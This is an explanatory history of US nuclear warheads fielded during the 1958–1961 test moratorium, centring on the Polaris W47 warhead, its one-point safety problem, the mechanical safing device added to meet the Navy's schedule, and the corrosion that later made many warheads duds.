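# US nuclear warheads fielded with unresolved safety flaws during the 1958–1961 test moratorium

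## What was the test moratorium, and what does it mean for a warhead to be one-point safe?

The test moratorium was a voluntary pause in nuclear explosive testing by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from November 1958 to September 1961. No treaty required it, and for much of that time each government was waiting to see whether another would test first. The moratorium covered only test explosions, so the United States kept producing warheads and putting new types into service, including the W47 for the Navy's Polaris submarine missile. Some of these warheads had safety or reliability faults that their designers could not resolve without explosive tests.

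The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, owned the American weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and its younger rival Livermore designed the nuclear parts of a warhead, and Sandia engineered most of the electrical and mechanical parts around them. The Department of Defense set the military requirements and deployed the finished weapons.

### From separate cores to sealed warheads

The first stage of a thermonuclear warhead, called the primary, is a fission device. Conventional high explosive compresses plutonium or enriched uranium until a chain reaction starts, and the energy released sets off the rest of the warhead. Concerns about accidents centre on the primary because a crash or fire can detonate its explosive.

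This hardly mattered in the bombs of the late 1940s, because the fissile core was stored apart from the explosive and crews put the two together only for a strike. Without the core, the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion, whatever happened to the rest of it. Stevens (2001), who spent three decades on weapon safety at Sandia, calls this control absolute rather than probabilistic in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. In the early 1950s designers added machinery that inserted the core in flight, which kept most of the protection and saved preparation time.

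In 1955 the United States first tested a boosted primary, in which small amounts of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, undergo fusion inside the fission device and flood it with neutrons. The gain in efficiency made warheads much smaller and lighter, enough to fit on missiles. But boosting also made it difficult, and in some cases impossible, to separate the core from the explosive mechanically (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987, *Hydronuclear Experiments*). The new designs were sealed warheads, which left the factory with the fissile material permanently inside the explosive.

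The military had its own reasons to like the sealed design. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) describes how it came together with two other ideas of the mid-1950s. These were the "wooden bomb", which could sit on a shelf like a piece of wood with almost no maintenance, and the alert force, which had to be ready to go within minutes because Soviet delivery systems had cut the warning time. Each idea made sense separately, but together they put complete weapons, containing everything needed for a nuclear detonation, on runways and in airborne bombers.

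Sandia Corporation counted 22 accidents to stockpile-quality weapons between 1950 and September 1961. The conventional explosive detonated in at least six of them, but none produced a nuclear yield. In February 1958 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission told the public that the possibility of an accidental nuclear explosion was "so remote as to be negligible", citing twelve years of moving weapons without one, according to the press dispatch *Report On Dangers Of Nuclear Weapon Mishap*. That record was weaker evidence than it sounded because nearly all of it came from weapons with removable cores. Sealed warheads had entered production only around the turn of 1957.

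### One-point safety

A primary gives its designed yield when its firing system sets off the explosive at several points simultaneously. An accidental detonation caused by a fragment, a fire or a hard landing will most likely start at one point and spread from there. A warhead is one-point safe if an accidental detonation starting at any single point of the explosive gives no significant nuclear yield. The conventional explosion can still kill people nearby and scatter plutonium downwind.

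The definition assumes that a detonation would begin at a single point. Stevens explains that one could in principle begin at two or more points at once, but that specialists agreed the chance was small enough to disregard.

In the late 1950s, weapon designers could not calculate whether a design was one-point safe. Thorn and Westervelt attribute this to the computers and physical models of the time, and conclude that only a nuclear test could establish the safety of a particular design. The laboratory detonated the device at one point and measured the yield, which was essentially zero for a safe design but might equal tons of high explosive for an unsafe one. Of the 29 tests Los Alamos made of boosted designs in the 1955, 1956 and 1957 series, more than a third were safety tests of this kind, and a bad result often meant further development tests.

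A one-point test shows only what happens when the explosive detonates at the point the designers chose. In June 1959, eight months into the moratorium, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer of Los Alamos reported that safety seemed to depend critically on where the detonation began, so a device that passed at one point could perhaps fail at another. Their analysis cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had become operational in 1958. Los Alamos responded with hydronuclear experiments, which use too little fissile material to release more than a tiny amount of nuclear energy.

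### The four-pound line and the one-in-a-million rule

Under today's American standard, "no significant yield" means that if the explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Stevens traces this wording to a letter that the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee sent to the Atomic Energy Commission on 3 April 1968. It would be unfair to judge a 1960 warhead by this standard without checking which part of it, the yield limit or the probability limit, already existed then.

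The four-pound limit was already in use during the moratorium. In 1961 Sandia Corporation described the figure as the established meaning of significant yield. It also reprinted a June 1959 memorandum in which Norris Bradbury, Edward Teller and Julius Molnar, the heads of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, proposed standard wording for future requirements. Under that wording, a warhead was to produce a nuclear yield equivalent to no more than four pounds of TNT if its explosive detonated by any means other than the intended firing system. The wording did not include a probability, and the requirement in force in 1963, which had almost the same form, did not include one either.

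The four-pound limit is strict. A yield of one ton, tiny for a nuclear weapon, is 500 times the limit, so a warhead that could produce tons of yield from a one-point detonation failed the rule in force at the time. However, designers in 1960 did not have to show how unlikely such a yield was.

The requirements of the 1950s did include probabilities, but these measured the chance that a weapon would produce a nuclear detonation spontaneously or by accident. For the earliest sealed warheads they ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000, according to a review by a Sandia colleague that Stevens cites. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (October 1957) surveyed the requirements and found that the figures varied for no evident reason. Many also left out human error, which the study guessed was ten times as likely a cause as component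 failure.

The choice of number was still unsettled. That study based its method on an Army study that had taken the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years, assigned each an equivalent nuclear yield based on its deaths and damage, and argued that a country that had survived disasters at that rate could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. The author admitted that this method neglected public reaction. The command published the paper for the exchange of ideas and did not endorse its conclusions.

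The change of 1968 came partly from a muddle about what the odds applied to. By 1967 people in the weapons programme generally took the one-point requirement to mean one in a million, although the text gave no such figure. At Los Alamos, however, the stated chance of a nuclear yield from detonation at a particular point was about one in a thousand. One could rescue the larger figure by supposing that an accident had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting at that point, and multiplying:

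1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Stevens disliked this reasoning because both factors were uncertain and multiplying them hides that uncertainty. The 1968 wording, read plainly, rules it out. The one-in-a-million limit applies once a detonation has begun, wherever it began, so a designer can't meet it by arguing that a vulnerable point is hard to hit.

A second letter, dated 14 March 1968, is often confused with the first. Carl Walske, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, used it to limit the probability of a nuclear detonation caused by malfunctioning components to one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident. He objected that the "one in a million" in the older requirements had no unit. If it meant per weapon, and the country had some 10,000 weapons, the national risk was about one in a hundred, which no politician could defend.

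Testing alone could not demonstrate odds this low, because showing with 95% confidence that an event has a probability below one in a million takes about three million trials without a single occurrence. The modern standard must therefore rely on calculations checked against a modest number of experiments, and in 1958 the calculations were not good enough for that.

### Safety and reliability

A warhead is safe if it will not produce a nuclear yield by accident. Its reliability is the probability that it works as designed when used deliberately. A warhead needs both properties, because one that could never detonate would be safe but useless as a weapon.

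Reliability was the older concern. According to Stevens, Los Alamos aimed for fewer than one dud in fifty thousand uses when there was fissile material for only a few bombs. A joint committee relaxed this to about one in a hundred in the early 1950s. By 1959 the goal for most weapons was a reliability of up to 0.995, or one failure in two hundred. Bradbury, Teller and Molnar wrote that the laboratories had worked toward this figure knowing they could never prove they had reached it, because enough tests would cost too much and take too long. Establishing 0.995 with 95% confidence takes roughly 600 consecutive successes.

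In the same memorandum they observed that safety and reliability often conflict. The clearest example is mechanical safing, in which a physical device prevents a nuclear yield until it is moved out of the way during arming. The device can make a primary safe even if the primary's design is not one-point safe, but it also adds a part that must work. The protection is lost if the device moves too early, and the warhead is a dud if it doesn't move when it should. A device that sticks once in a hundred times limits the weapon's reliability to 0.99, below the 1959 goal, even if every other component works perfectly.

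This is why designers generally preferred a primary that was safe by design, with nothing to remove. Livermore, though, was already pressing for mechanical safing in the late 1950s. Stevens describes an early Livermore mechanism that went into a Navy weapon and later failed because of friction in the sealed interior.

The conflict also arose over electrical parts. In 1958 Sandia wanted to fit the warhead of the Army's Jupiter missile with a switch that would keep an arming circuit open until it sensed the deceleration of re-entry, to prevent anyone handling the warhead on the ground from arming it by mistake. An Army project officer objected that a fault in the switch might interfere with arming at the critical moment. Sandia reversed the switch so that it responded to the launch instead. This gave the same protection on the ground, and any interference would occur well before that moment.

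Making a weapon safer could make it less reliable, but how much depended on the design. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project warned that safety carried to extremes could leave the services with a militarily useless weapon, and doubted that they would accept any further loss of reliability. Four years later, Sandia Corporation thought people overstated the conflict, because good design could often improve safety with negligible drawbacks and a safer weapon could be kept at higher readiness. The Jupiter switch supports Sandia's view, but it took a clever modification, and someone had to confirm that the modified part worked. Confirming that a modified primary worked required a nuclear test.

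### The terms of the pause

In 1958, Soviet and Western experts meeting in Geneva agreed that an inspection system could monitor compliance with a test ban. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). The talks were to open by 31 October.

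The laboratories thus had about ten weeks' notice. They used it to run a last test series in Nevada in September and October. Thorn and Westervelt describe the series as almost entirely devoted to one-point safety and only partially successful. Among designs that the laboratories had already proved at full yield, some appeared safe and others did not, and nobody yet understood why. The last American test took place on 30 October, and testing stopped the next day with the series unfinished, as Eisenhower acknowledged a week later in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). He declared that the United States was released from its offer because the Soviet Union had gone on testing into November, but said it would hold off "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped too.

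In 1959 the United States and Britain extended the pause from 31 October to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union announced that it would not test until another country did, Time reported. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would expire on the 31st (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). The United States considered itself free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. Thorn and Westervelt call this a decision to continue the suspension, which fits what happened better than it fits Eisenhower's announcement. The ban lasted another twenty months but could have ended at any time, so American designers found it hard to plan their work either with tests or without them.

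In his December statement, Eisenhower also said that weapon research, development and "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. No one had offered to stop production or deployment. The line between an experiment and a test was less clear, and Thorn and Westervelt write that there was no policy on very small nuclear releases when the moratorium began. The government made one only when the safety problem forced it to. At the end of 1959 it ruled that hydronuclear experiments, with any nuclear yield held below the equivalent of one pound of explosive, were not weapon tests. By August 1961 Glenn Seaborg, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to raise the limit for laboratory experiments to one ton, two thousand times higher. Kennedy thought the idea deserved consideration (*Memorandum from President Kennedy to Bundy, August 7*, 1961).

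On 30 August, the White House (1961) condemned the Soviet Union's decision to resume testing, and the Soviet tests began on 1 September. Four days later, Kennedy ordered American tests to restart in the laboratory and underground in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961). The first, on 15 September, was a small explosion in a tunnel under a Nevada mesa (Realtime1960s).

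## Why was the Polaris warhead built to so tight a schedule?

Livermore designed the W47 under two deadlines. The Navy wanted its first submarine with armed Polaris missiles ready in October 1960, years earlier than originally planned. The test moratorium meant that Livermore had to finish any nuclear tests of the warhead by the end of October 1958.

### A promise at Woods Hole

The Navy came late to ballistic missiles. In February 1955 a panel of scientists advising Eisenhower recommended building missiles with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles, based on land or on ships, as a stopgap until the country had intercontinental missiles in useful numbers, which the panel expected around 1965. Eisenhower would fund only four ballistic missile programmes, and the Air Force and the Army already held all four. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who became Chief of Naval Operations that August, got the Navy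 in by joining the Army's Jupiter programme. In November he created the Special Projects Office to run the Navy's share outside its normal bureaus, and he soon put Rear Admiral William Raborn in charge.

Jupiter was poorly suited to ships. It burned liquid fuel, which is dangerous to handle at sea. The solid-fuel version that Raborn's engineers sketched would have been over 41 feet tall and weighed more than 80 tons, according to the Naval Submarine League. A submarine built to carry four of these missiles would have been the largest in the world, and it would have had to surface to fire. The Navy hoped to have this system ready for evaluation by 1965.

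A lighter warhead would allow a much smaller missile. In the summer of 1956 the Navy sponsored Project Nobska, a study of anti-submarine warfare, at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* recounts that on 18 July Edward Teller of Livermore told the participants that a much lighter one-megaton warhead would be feasible within five years. Teller had been talking about torpedoes, but when someone asked whether the idea applied to the Navy's missile, he replied, "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?" J. Carson Mark of Los Alamos first insisted that Teller's warhead couldn't be built, then conceded that one that small might yield half a megaton.

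The Polaris warhead had to be less than a tenth the size of any earlier weapon of its kind, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Harold Brown, who was responsible for the second stage of the design at Livermore, was not especially optimistic, but he and his colleagues set to work. Teller did have something to go on, because a few days earlier Livermore's director, Herbert York, had told the Atomic Energy Commission that the laboratory was on the verge of a small, light hydrogen bomb. York's confidence rested on two ideas that had shown promise in the latest Nevada tests, according to the source notes for chapter nineteen of Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

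Burke asked the commission to vouch for Teller's forecast. It gave unconditional support on 27 September, ten weeks after Teller spoke, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Raborn could now propose a missile of about 30,000 pounds, less than a fifth of the weight of the solid-fuel Jupiter. In November he told the Secretary of Defense that it would save 500 million dollars. On 8 December 1956 the Defense Department ordered the Navy to leave the Jupiter programme and develop Polaris, which depended on a warhead that did not yet exist.

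The Navy was more flexible about the warhead's yield than about its size. According to the encyclopaedia article *UGM-27 Polaris*, it mattered little whether the yield was half a megaton or one, provided that the warhead fitted the missile and met the deadline. In a January 1957 study for Burke, the preferred yield was one megaton, but 400 kilotons was acceptable. The specification that followed called for 600 kilotons, which was closer to Mark's cautious figure than to Teller's.

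### From 1965 to 1960

The date for the first Polaris submarine moved twice in 1957.

| When the date was set | When the submarine system was due |
|---|---|
| January 1957 | 1965, after a version for surface ships by 1961 |
| July 1957 | 1 January 1963 |
| December 1957 | October 1960 |

On 15 May 1957, months before Sputnik, the Soviet Union began test flights of the R-7, a rocket big enough to carry a heavy warhead to the United States. American bombers were based at known locations, and a surprise missile attack might destroy most of them on the ground. Launchers that the enemy could not find therefore became more valuable. Submarines could hide more easily than surface ships, so in June the Special Projects Office proposed installing sixteen missiles in the middle of a nuclear submarine already under construction. Adapting an existing hull saved two years. Livermore received the warhead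 assignment in August, with an initial operational date of 1963 and full capability due by 1965.

On 4 October an R-7 put Sputnik into orbit, and the alarm in Washington gave Raborn's office an opportunity it had already prepared for. On 26 November senior officials learned that Polaris could go to sea in October 1960. The Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, accepted the new plan on 9 December and tripled the programme's funding. In his report on that month's progress, *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, he told the President that every ballistic missile programme except the Air Force's Titan was now on a faster schedule.

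The Defense Department formally asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a faster warhead on 12 December, three days after McElroy had accepted the plan. The request was no surprise, because officials had already sounded out Livermore and tests in Nevada had supported its design. On 2 January 1958 the commission's chairman, Strauss, wrote to the Deputy Secretary of Defense that the commission had begun to examine whether it could meet the new date and how the effort would affect other weapon programmes (*Development of Polaris Missile System*, 1958). He promised the results later, but was already revising the next test series to fit the new schedule.

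When Livermore took on the warhead, its designers expected to have about 65 months before the first submarine was operational. They got 39, a severe cut of a little over two years. Livermore's history describes the first patrol as five years ahead of the original schedule, which is true if one counts from 1965. In 1958 defence analysts called the missile schedule extremely tight and expected it to slip, though they thought the situation urgent enough to justify trying. The schedule hardly slipped, and the submarine George Washington left on the first patrol on 15 November 1960 with sixteen armed missiles.

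### Rivals for the mission and the warhead

Much of Raborn's trouble came from inside the Navy. When senior admirals heard a briefing on the newly approved programme, not one was enthusiastic, and most expected it to drain the Navy's budget and then fail. Spinardi (2009), in *Building Polaris*, quotes Raborn's view of the job: "Get the money, and keep other people off our program managers' backs". Raborn carried a letter from Burke that gave Polaris priority over every other Navy programme.

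Sapolsky's (1972) study of how the office succeeded, *The Polaris System Development*, describes its leaders' bureaucratic strategies. They presented Polaris as vital to the nation, brought possible critics inside, cultivated a reputation for efficient management, and kept short-term goals modest to hold on to long-term support. The last strategy shaped the schedule most directly, as the Navy was prepared to trade performance for an early date. In 1955 the scientists had asked for a range of 1,500 nautical miles, but the Navy settled for about 1,200 in the first version. Burke said openly that this was "not an ultimate missile" and that the Navy would keep improving it after it was installed.

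The Navy had good reason to care about the date, because the Air Force had a head start. In January 1957, nine months before Sputnik, Navy planners were already treating competition with the Air Force as a reason to hurry and to accept interim solutions in the first missile. The stakes grew as Burke argued that a small force, made up mainly of Polaris submarines, was enough to deter the Soviet Union (National Security Archive, *How Much is Enough?*, 2009). If the government had accepted this, it would have had much less reason to buy large numbers of Air Force bombers and missiles. The argument continued after the first patrol. In January 1961, Raborn's Special Projects Office compared Polaris with the Air Force's new solid-fuel missile in *A Comparison of the Polaris and Hardened and Dispersed Minuteman Weapons Systems* (1961).

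The U.S. Navy's *Polaris System Speedup* (1960), a secret newsletter that Burke's office sent to admirals and generals on 11 April that year, stated that deployment dates "must be met". Its writer answered fourteen criticisms, several of them from people who preferred missiles in underground silos or on railway cars, and ended by hoping that others might see the Navy's needs and give it more than 25% of the defence budget. He also told readers that the nuclear device in the warhead was proven. Livermore had by then gone more than seventeen months without a nuclear test, and the newsletter does not mention the warhead's safety, which was still a problem.

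The rivalry between the laboratories influenced the promise more than the date. The government founded Livermore in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, and Los Alamos resented it from the start. That year the press wrongly credited Livermore with the first hydrogen bomb test, which Los Alamos had carried out. Los Alamos scientists were gleeful when Livermore's first two tests failed in 1953.

Sybil Francis's MIT thesis on the two laboratories, *Warhead politics*, attributes their different strategies to the incentives they faced. The military wanted new weapons and Congress favoured competition, but an informal rule discouraged the laboratories from duplicating each other's work. Livermore, as the "second lab", therefore had to find weapons to offer that Los Alamos was not already supplying. The Polaris warhead, which Mark had just called impossible, was an obvious candidate.

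Competition had helped to produce Livermore's ambitious offer, but little of it remained once the offer was made. Los Alamos sent only token representation to the 1957 feasibility study, and Livermore got the assignment. The Navy does not seem to have had a second design to fall back on if Livermore ran into difficulty.

### The rush to test

The commission's plans for 1958 centred on Hardtack, a series of tests in the Pacific that began on 28 April. In November 1957 it had approved 22 firm shots. After the Defense Department's request, the commission's staff reported that these would not provide the data for an early Polaris. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Operation Hardtack Test Program* (1958) raised the total to 24. The staff dropped some tests and added others, including one for an air-defence missile, so the programme changed more than the new total suggests. Three shots were for the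 Polaris warhead.

The commission also planned up to ten tests of one-point safety in Nevada, three in the spring and the rest in the autumn. It had to carry out two of the spring tests as early as possible to meet the Polaris schedule. So at first the Navy's deadline moved some safety testing forward and did not lead anyone to skip it.

Eisenhower's offer to suspend testing upset this plan, because designers normally used one round of tests to decide what to try in the next, and there was now time for only one more round. At the end of August John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss as the commission's chairman, sent Eisenhower a list of the tests the commission could carry out by 31 October. *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (McCone)* (1958) proposed nine nuclear shots in Nevada, six of them already planned, and up to seven one-point safety tests. Eisenhower approved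 the list on 29 August. The laboratories kept adding to it and carried out 37 tests, more than twice the number in McCone's letter, with at least six on the last two days.

Three tests for Polaris remained on 30 October. In the first, Livermore detonated a mock-up of a warhead that it had not shown to be one-point safe, and got the yield it wanted. The second showed that a reduced-mass version was one-point safe. The third, another mock-up detonation, was held up that afternoon because atmospheric conditions could have carried a damaging blast wave to Las Vegas. General Alfred Starbird, who directed the commission's weapons work, approved a new attempt at 11:30 that night. The weather changed again, and the team postponed the shot until two in the morning.

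By then it would have been 31 October, the day the Geneva talks were to open. Starbird consulted the State Department and cancelled the test because of how it would look. He told the commissioners that there would always be a question about the decision, given the shot's importance to Polaris, but that the other considerations mattered more. They agreed unanimously.

The two deadlines left Livermore very little time for testing. The last American test before the moratorium came ten and a half months after the formal request for a faster warhead. The designers then had to finish the warhead and get it into production without another nuclear test. The first Polaris patrol, by the George Washington, began two years and sixteen days after that last test, and the United States did not test again until ten months into the deployment that followed. The Navy first fired a Polaris with a live warhead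 on 6 May 1962, almost eighteen months after the first patrol began.

The laboratories also could not simply resume testing where they had stopped. John Foster, whose division at Livermore had developed small primaries, recalled in the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) that the country dismantled most of its testing infrastructure after the suspension. The Navy still did not relax its schedule. On 6 December 1958, five weeks after the cancelled shot, Burke assured the National Security Council that the Navy knew it could get a warhead for the missile. In the spring of 1960 the government approved a further acceleration, with $16 million to finish seven of the first nine submarines earlier.

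### Was there a race?

American officials correctly believed that the Soviet Union could build a rocket that could reach the United States, but they were much less certain how many it would deploy. Many people came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Democrats campaigned on this before the 1960 election and pressed Eisenhower's administration to close the gap with missiles that could survive an attack. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to conclude that the Soviet Union had deployed few intercontinental missiles and that the United States was ahead.

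In December 1957, US officials had seen the Soviet R-7 missile fly and knew that their own bombers were vulnerable. They had no reliable way to count Soviet missiles, since the satellite evidence came later. Their fear was sincere and, given what they knew, reasonable. It probably accounts for most of the decision to move the Polaris target date from 1963 to 1960.

But Polaris was one of several responses to that fear, and not the earliest. McElroy estimated that Thor and Jupiter would be operational in December 1958 and Atlas, the first intercontinental missile, in June 1959. If Polaris had been delayed by a year, the country would still have had three types of missile as well as its bombers. Polaris was valuable because, unlike these weapons, it would not be based on land at known positions. That was a good reason to want it soon, but it doesn't show that October 1960 was the latest safe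 date.

Domestic pressures help to explain why the Navy was so attached to the 1960 date. Its planners had been hurrying to catch up with the Air Force since before Sputnik, and Raborn had promised results to a Navy that doubted him. The end of testing came out of negotiations with the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower chose the day it took effect, and the commission chose to observe it to the hour. After that, no Soviet action prevented Washington from giving Livermore more time. The government had adopted the 1960 date when it expected testing to continue, and did not change it when testing stopped.

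## How did the Polaris warhead enter service with a safety problem, and what did the remedy cost?

When the test moratorium began, Livermore had a Polaris warhead that gave the right yield when fired but might also give a nuclear yield in an accident. Livermore added a mechanical safing device to the primary, and the Navy got its warheads on time. The device corroded in storage, and after some years a large fraction of the warheads would not have exploded if fired. Livermore had to replace the whole primary.

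The main official account of these events is less than a page long. It appears in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso 1987), written for six members of Congress who wanted to know whether past faults in the stockpile proved that the country had to keep testing. Miller, Brown and Alonso all worked at Livermore, and they argued that it did. They had access to classified records and admitted some embarrassing things about the W47, their own laboratory's warhead, but they gave no dates or percentages for it. Those come from unofficial histories, which deserve less trust.

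### What Livermore knew when testing stopped

Unofficial histories trace the problem to Neptune, a test in Nevada shortly before the moratorium. Livermore set off the explosive in the W47's primary at a single point and got a nuclear yield of about 100 tons of TNT, roughly 50,000 times the safety limit of four pounds.

The two Polaris tests of 30 October left Livermore with one version that gave the right yield and a lighter one that was one-point safe. Livermore needed a single version that met both requirements, which may have been the purpose of the shot that General Starbird cancelled that night.

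Even the good safety result applied only to a detonation started at the point the designers had tested. Miller and colleagues state that before the moratorium Livermore was unable to make the W47 inherently one-point safe, meaning safe without a device that had to be removed. They add that the moratorium prevented the tests needed to develop such a design.

The doubts about the warhead's safety were two years old when the first Polaris submarine sailed. Livermore knew about them, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which had scheduled the safety tests, presumably did too.

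It is harder to establish what the Navy's leaders knew. Admiral Burke's assurance to the National Security Council and the newsletter that called the nuclear device proven were both defensible if they referred only to the warhead's yield, but neither would have alerted its audience to a safety problem. The Navy's technical staff may well have known more than the newsletter's readers, but Miller and colleagues do not discuss who told whom.

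### Four ways to deal with an unsafe primary

The laboratory, the commission and the Navy could delay the warhead, redesign the primary without testing it, ask for an exception to the moratorium, or keep the primary and add mechanical safing. Miller and colleagues do not describe how anyone weighed these choices, so the reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances.

Delay was the most cautious choice, but the way the weapons programme was run made delay difficult. According to Stevens, the laboratories worked to a delivery schedule based on a stockpile memorandum that the President personally approved each year. People at Sandia treated the schedule's dates as "absolute requirements", and Stevens knew of none that the commission had missed. When a review of the agencies' responsibilities challenged this record, two Sandia engineers documented that every slip was attributable to another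 agency, which ended a dispute that could have changed how the government divided the work. Stevens is describing the culture of the whole programme and does not apply this to the W47, but the account suggests that a laboratory would have found it hard to volunteer that its warhead wasn't ready.

Nobody in 1959 could have known how long a delay would last, either. Testing resumed ten months after the first patrol began, and Livermore would still have needed time to develop, test and produce a safe primary. Waiting would therefore have delayed the first patrol by more than a year.

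The lighter version that had passed on 30 October was an obvious starting point for a redesign without a test. But a primary also has to release enough energy to set off the warhead's second stage. Miller and colleagues explain that if boosting is weaker than expected, the second stage may not ignite. Changes that make an accidental yield less likely can also reduce the intended yield, and Livermore could not confidently calculate the result. If it had guessed wrong, every warhead might have failed in the same way.

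Miller and colleagues describe a much later case in which such a guess was wrong. Los Alamos put the warhead for an air-launched cruise missile through extensive non-nuclear tests, including some at low temperature, and found no sign of trouble. When the laboratory exploded one at low temperature, the primary gave only a small fraction of its expected yield. Its designers had far better computers than anyone had in 1959 and experience from many more tests.

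The President had to approve any exception to the moratorium. The commission had just given up a Polaris test for the sake of appearances, so it was unlikely to ask for one a few months later. Even after Eisenhower's promise expired at the end of 1959, a Polaris test would have meant ending the pause over one warhead. Hydronuclear experiments could help with one-point safety, but they could not show that a new primary would reach full yield.

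Mechanical safing avoided all of these difficulties and let Livermore keep the primary that had given the right yield. Miller and colleagues point out that designers had already used such devices successfully in other weapons, and that some weapons still had them in 1987. They write that the W47's designers "had every confidence that the weapon would meet its intended mission".

The choice also fits the Defense Department's ranking of warhead requirements, at least in later years. Miller and colleagues gave the order in 1987, with nuclear safety first, size and weight second, and operational reliability fourth, just ahead of yield. If designers in 1958 worked to a similar ranking, they had little freedom on the first two, because the warhead had to be safe and had to fit a missile whose dimensions the Navy had already set. They had more room to compromise on reliability, some of which they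 put at risk by adding a moving part.

With the date fixed, this was probably the best of the four choices, but it depended on being able to repair the warhead later. Miller and colleagues write that the laboratories never certify a weapon unconditionally, and that one seldom-stated condition is having adequate programmes for finding, assessing and fixing faults. They believe that nobody can meet this condition indefinitely without nuclear tests. In 1960 nobody knew whether or when testing would resume. By the standard that Livermore itself set out in 1987, deploying the W47 was a gamble that tests would be available if something went wrong.

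### What the device did, and what nobody could test

The device had to stay inside the primary through years of storage, handling and patrols, and then a small motor had to move it all the way out during arming.

If a primary is inherently one-point safe, preventing accidental electrical arming gives adequate protection. For the W47, analysts also had to make sure that no accident could move the safety device. Once the device was out, the crew had a primary that Livermore had not been able to make safe.

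Engineers could check some of this without a nuclear test. They could run the mechanism repeatedly to count how often it moved fully, and they could shake, heat and cool it. But they didn't have time to see how years of storage would affect it. According to unofficial histories, production of the first warheads began in April 1960, about eighteen months after testing stopped. By then, no finished device could have spent even two years inside a sealed warhead.

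Engineers often heat parts to speed up ageing, and Miller and colleagues mention accelerated ageing tests among Livermore's later precautions. Such tests work best for reactions that engineers already suspect. A sealed warhead holds explosive, plastics, metals and reactive nuclear materials close together for years, and engineers can easily miss a slow reaction between two of them.

A nuclear test in 1959 would not have found this problem either. The testers would have used a new warhead, its device would have moved properly, and the test would have succeeded. A few more nuclear tests earlier, however, might have allowed Livermore to produce a primary that needed no device.

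Livermore turned to mechanical safing because it could no longer test, so it had probably never exploded a complete W47 with the safing device installed when the George Washington left on patrol. It had evidence that the primary worked and separate evidence that the mechanism moved. Livermore could reasonably infer from these that the complete warhead would work, but it probably had no direct evidence.

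### Into service

Unofficial histories report that factories made 300 warheads in the first production run, between April and June 1960, and that the military retired all of them in June, before the first patrol, because of doubts about their reliability. Production then continued until 1964 in two versions, the Y1 with a yield of 600 kilotons and the Y2 with a yield of 1.2 megatons.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's own history of the Polaris programme describes its public successes but leaves out the safing device and everything that followed from it. The history includes the George Washington's first launch of a functional Polaris missile on 20 July 1960, four months before the submarine's first patrol. It also describes a ceremony at Livermore on 3 March 1961, when the Navy gave Edward Teller and Harold Brown its highest civilian honour and the laboratory received a certificate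 of merit.

The design deserved the praise, but everything that impressed the Navy in 1961 was visible on the day of delivery. Only after a few years in storage would it become clear whether the safing device lasted.

### Frigate Bird

The United States has fired a long-range ballistic missile with a live warhead only once, when the Navy launched a Polaris on 6 May 1962 in a test named Frigate Bird. The submarine Ethan Allen, submerged in the Pacific, fired the missile toward Christmas Island. It flew about 1,000 nautical miles, and the warhead exploded at 11,000 feet, a little over a mile from the intended point. Two other submarines watched from about thirty miles away. Unofficial accounts put the yield at about 600 kilotons, the full design yield of the Y1.

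Livermore's history presents Frigate Bird as a complete operational test that fully demonstrated the system. The test was good evidence that the parts worked together: a submarine could launch the missile from under water, the warhead could survive the flight, the safing device could move out of the way, and the primary could then set off the second stage. This evidence was useful because Livermore had been unable to fire the warhead at all for three and a half years.

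It showed very little about the rest of the stockpile. If three quarters of the warheads had been duds, one picked at random would still have worked a quarter of the time. Someone who thought beforehand that the warheads were equally likely to be 95% reliable or 25% reliable should have come away favouring the higher figure by about four to one:

0.95 / 0.25 = 3.8

That is a useful shift, but far from proof. At the 95% confidence level, one success in one trial rules out only a reliability below 5%. Three successes in a row would have ruled out 25%, and showing a reliability of at least 90% would have taken 29 straight successes. The laboratories' stated goal was 99.5%.

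These sums also assume that the Navy picked the warhead at random. Livermore calls the missile a "stockpile Polaris", but critics later objected that technicians had modified the warhead before the shot, so it did not necessarily represent the others. Both descriptions can be true, since technicians could have modified the warhead of a missile taken from the stockpile. Livermore identifies the missile as an A-1, the first version of Polaris, while other accounts call it the longer-range A-2.

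The warheads' age was a bigger limitation than any of this. In May 1962 the oldest warheads in service were about two years old, and the safing device got worse with time. Even a hundred successful shots that spring would not have shown how many warheads would still work in 1966. The yield also matches the Y1, whereas the worst figures for duds concern the Y2.

### Corrosion

The W47 developed three faults in service that involved nuclear tests, by Miller and colleagues' account. Two of them came from corrosion.

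During routine maintenance, technicians noticed corrosion on the fissile material. Livermore tested a device that simulated the damage to learn how much corrosion a warhead could tolerate. The military then removed from the stockpile only the warheads that exceeded that limit.

The corrosion in the safing mechanism was worse. When technicians tested the mechanism in a sample of warheads, many did not finish arming and would have been duds. Miller and colleagues write that the number of duds was increasing as the warheads aged and that the problem "did not lend itself to a viable engineering solution".

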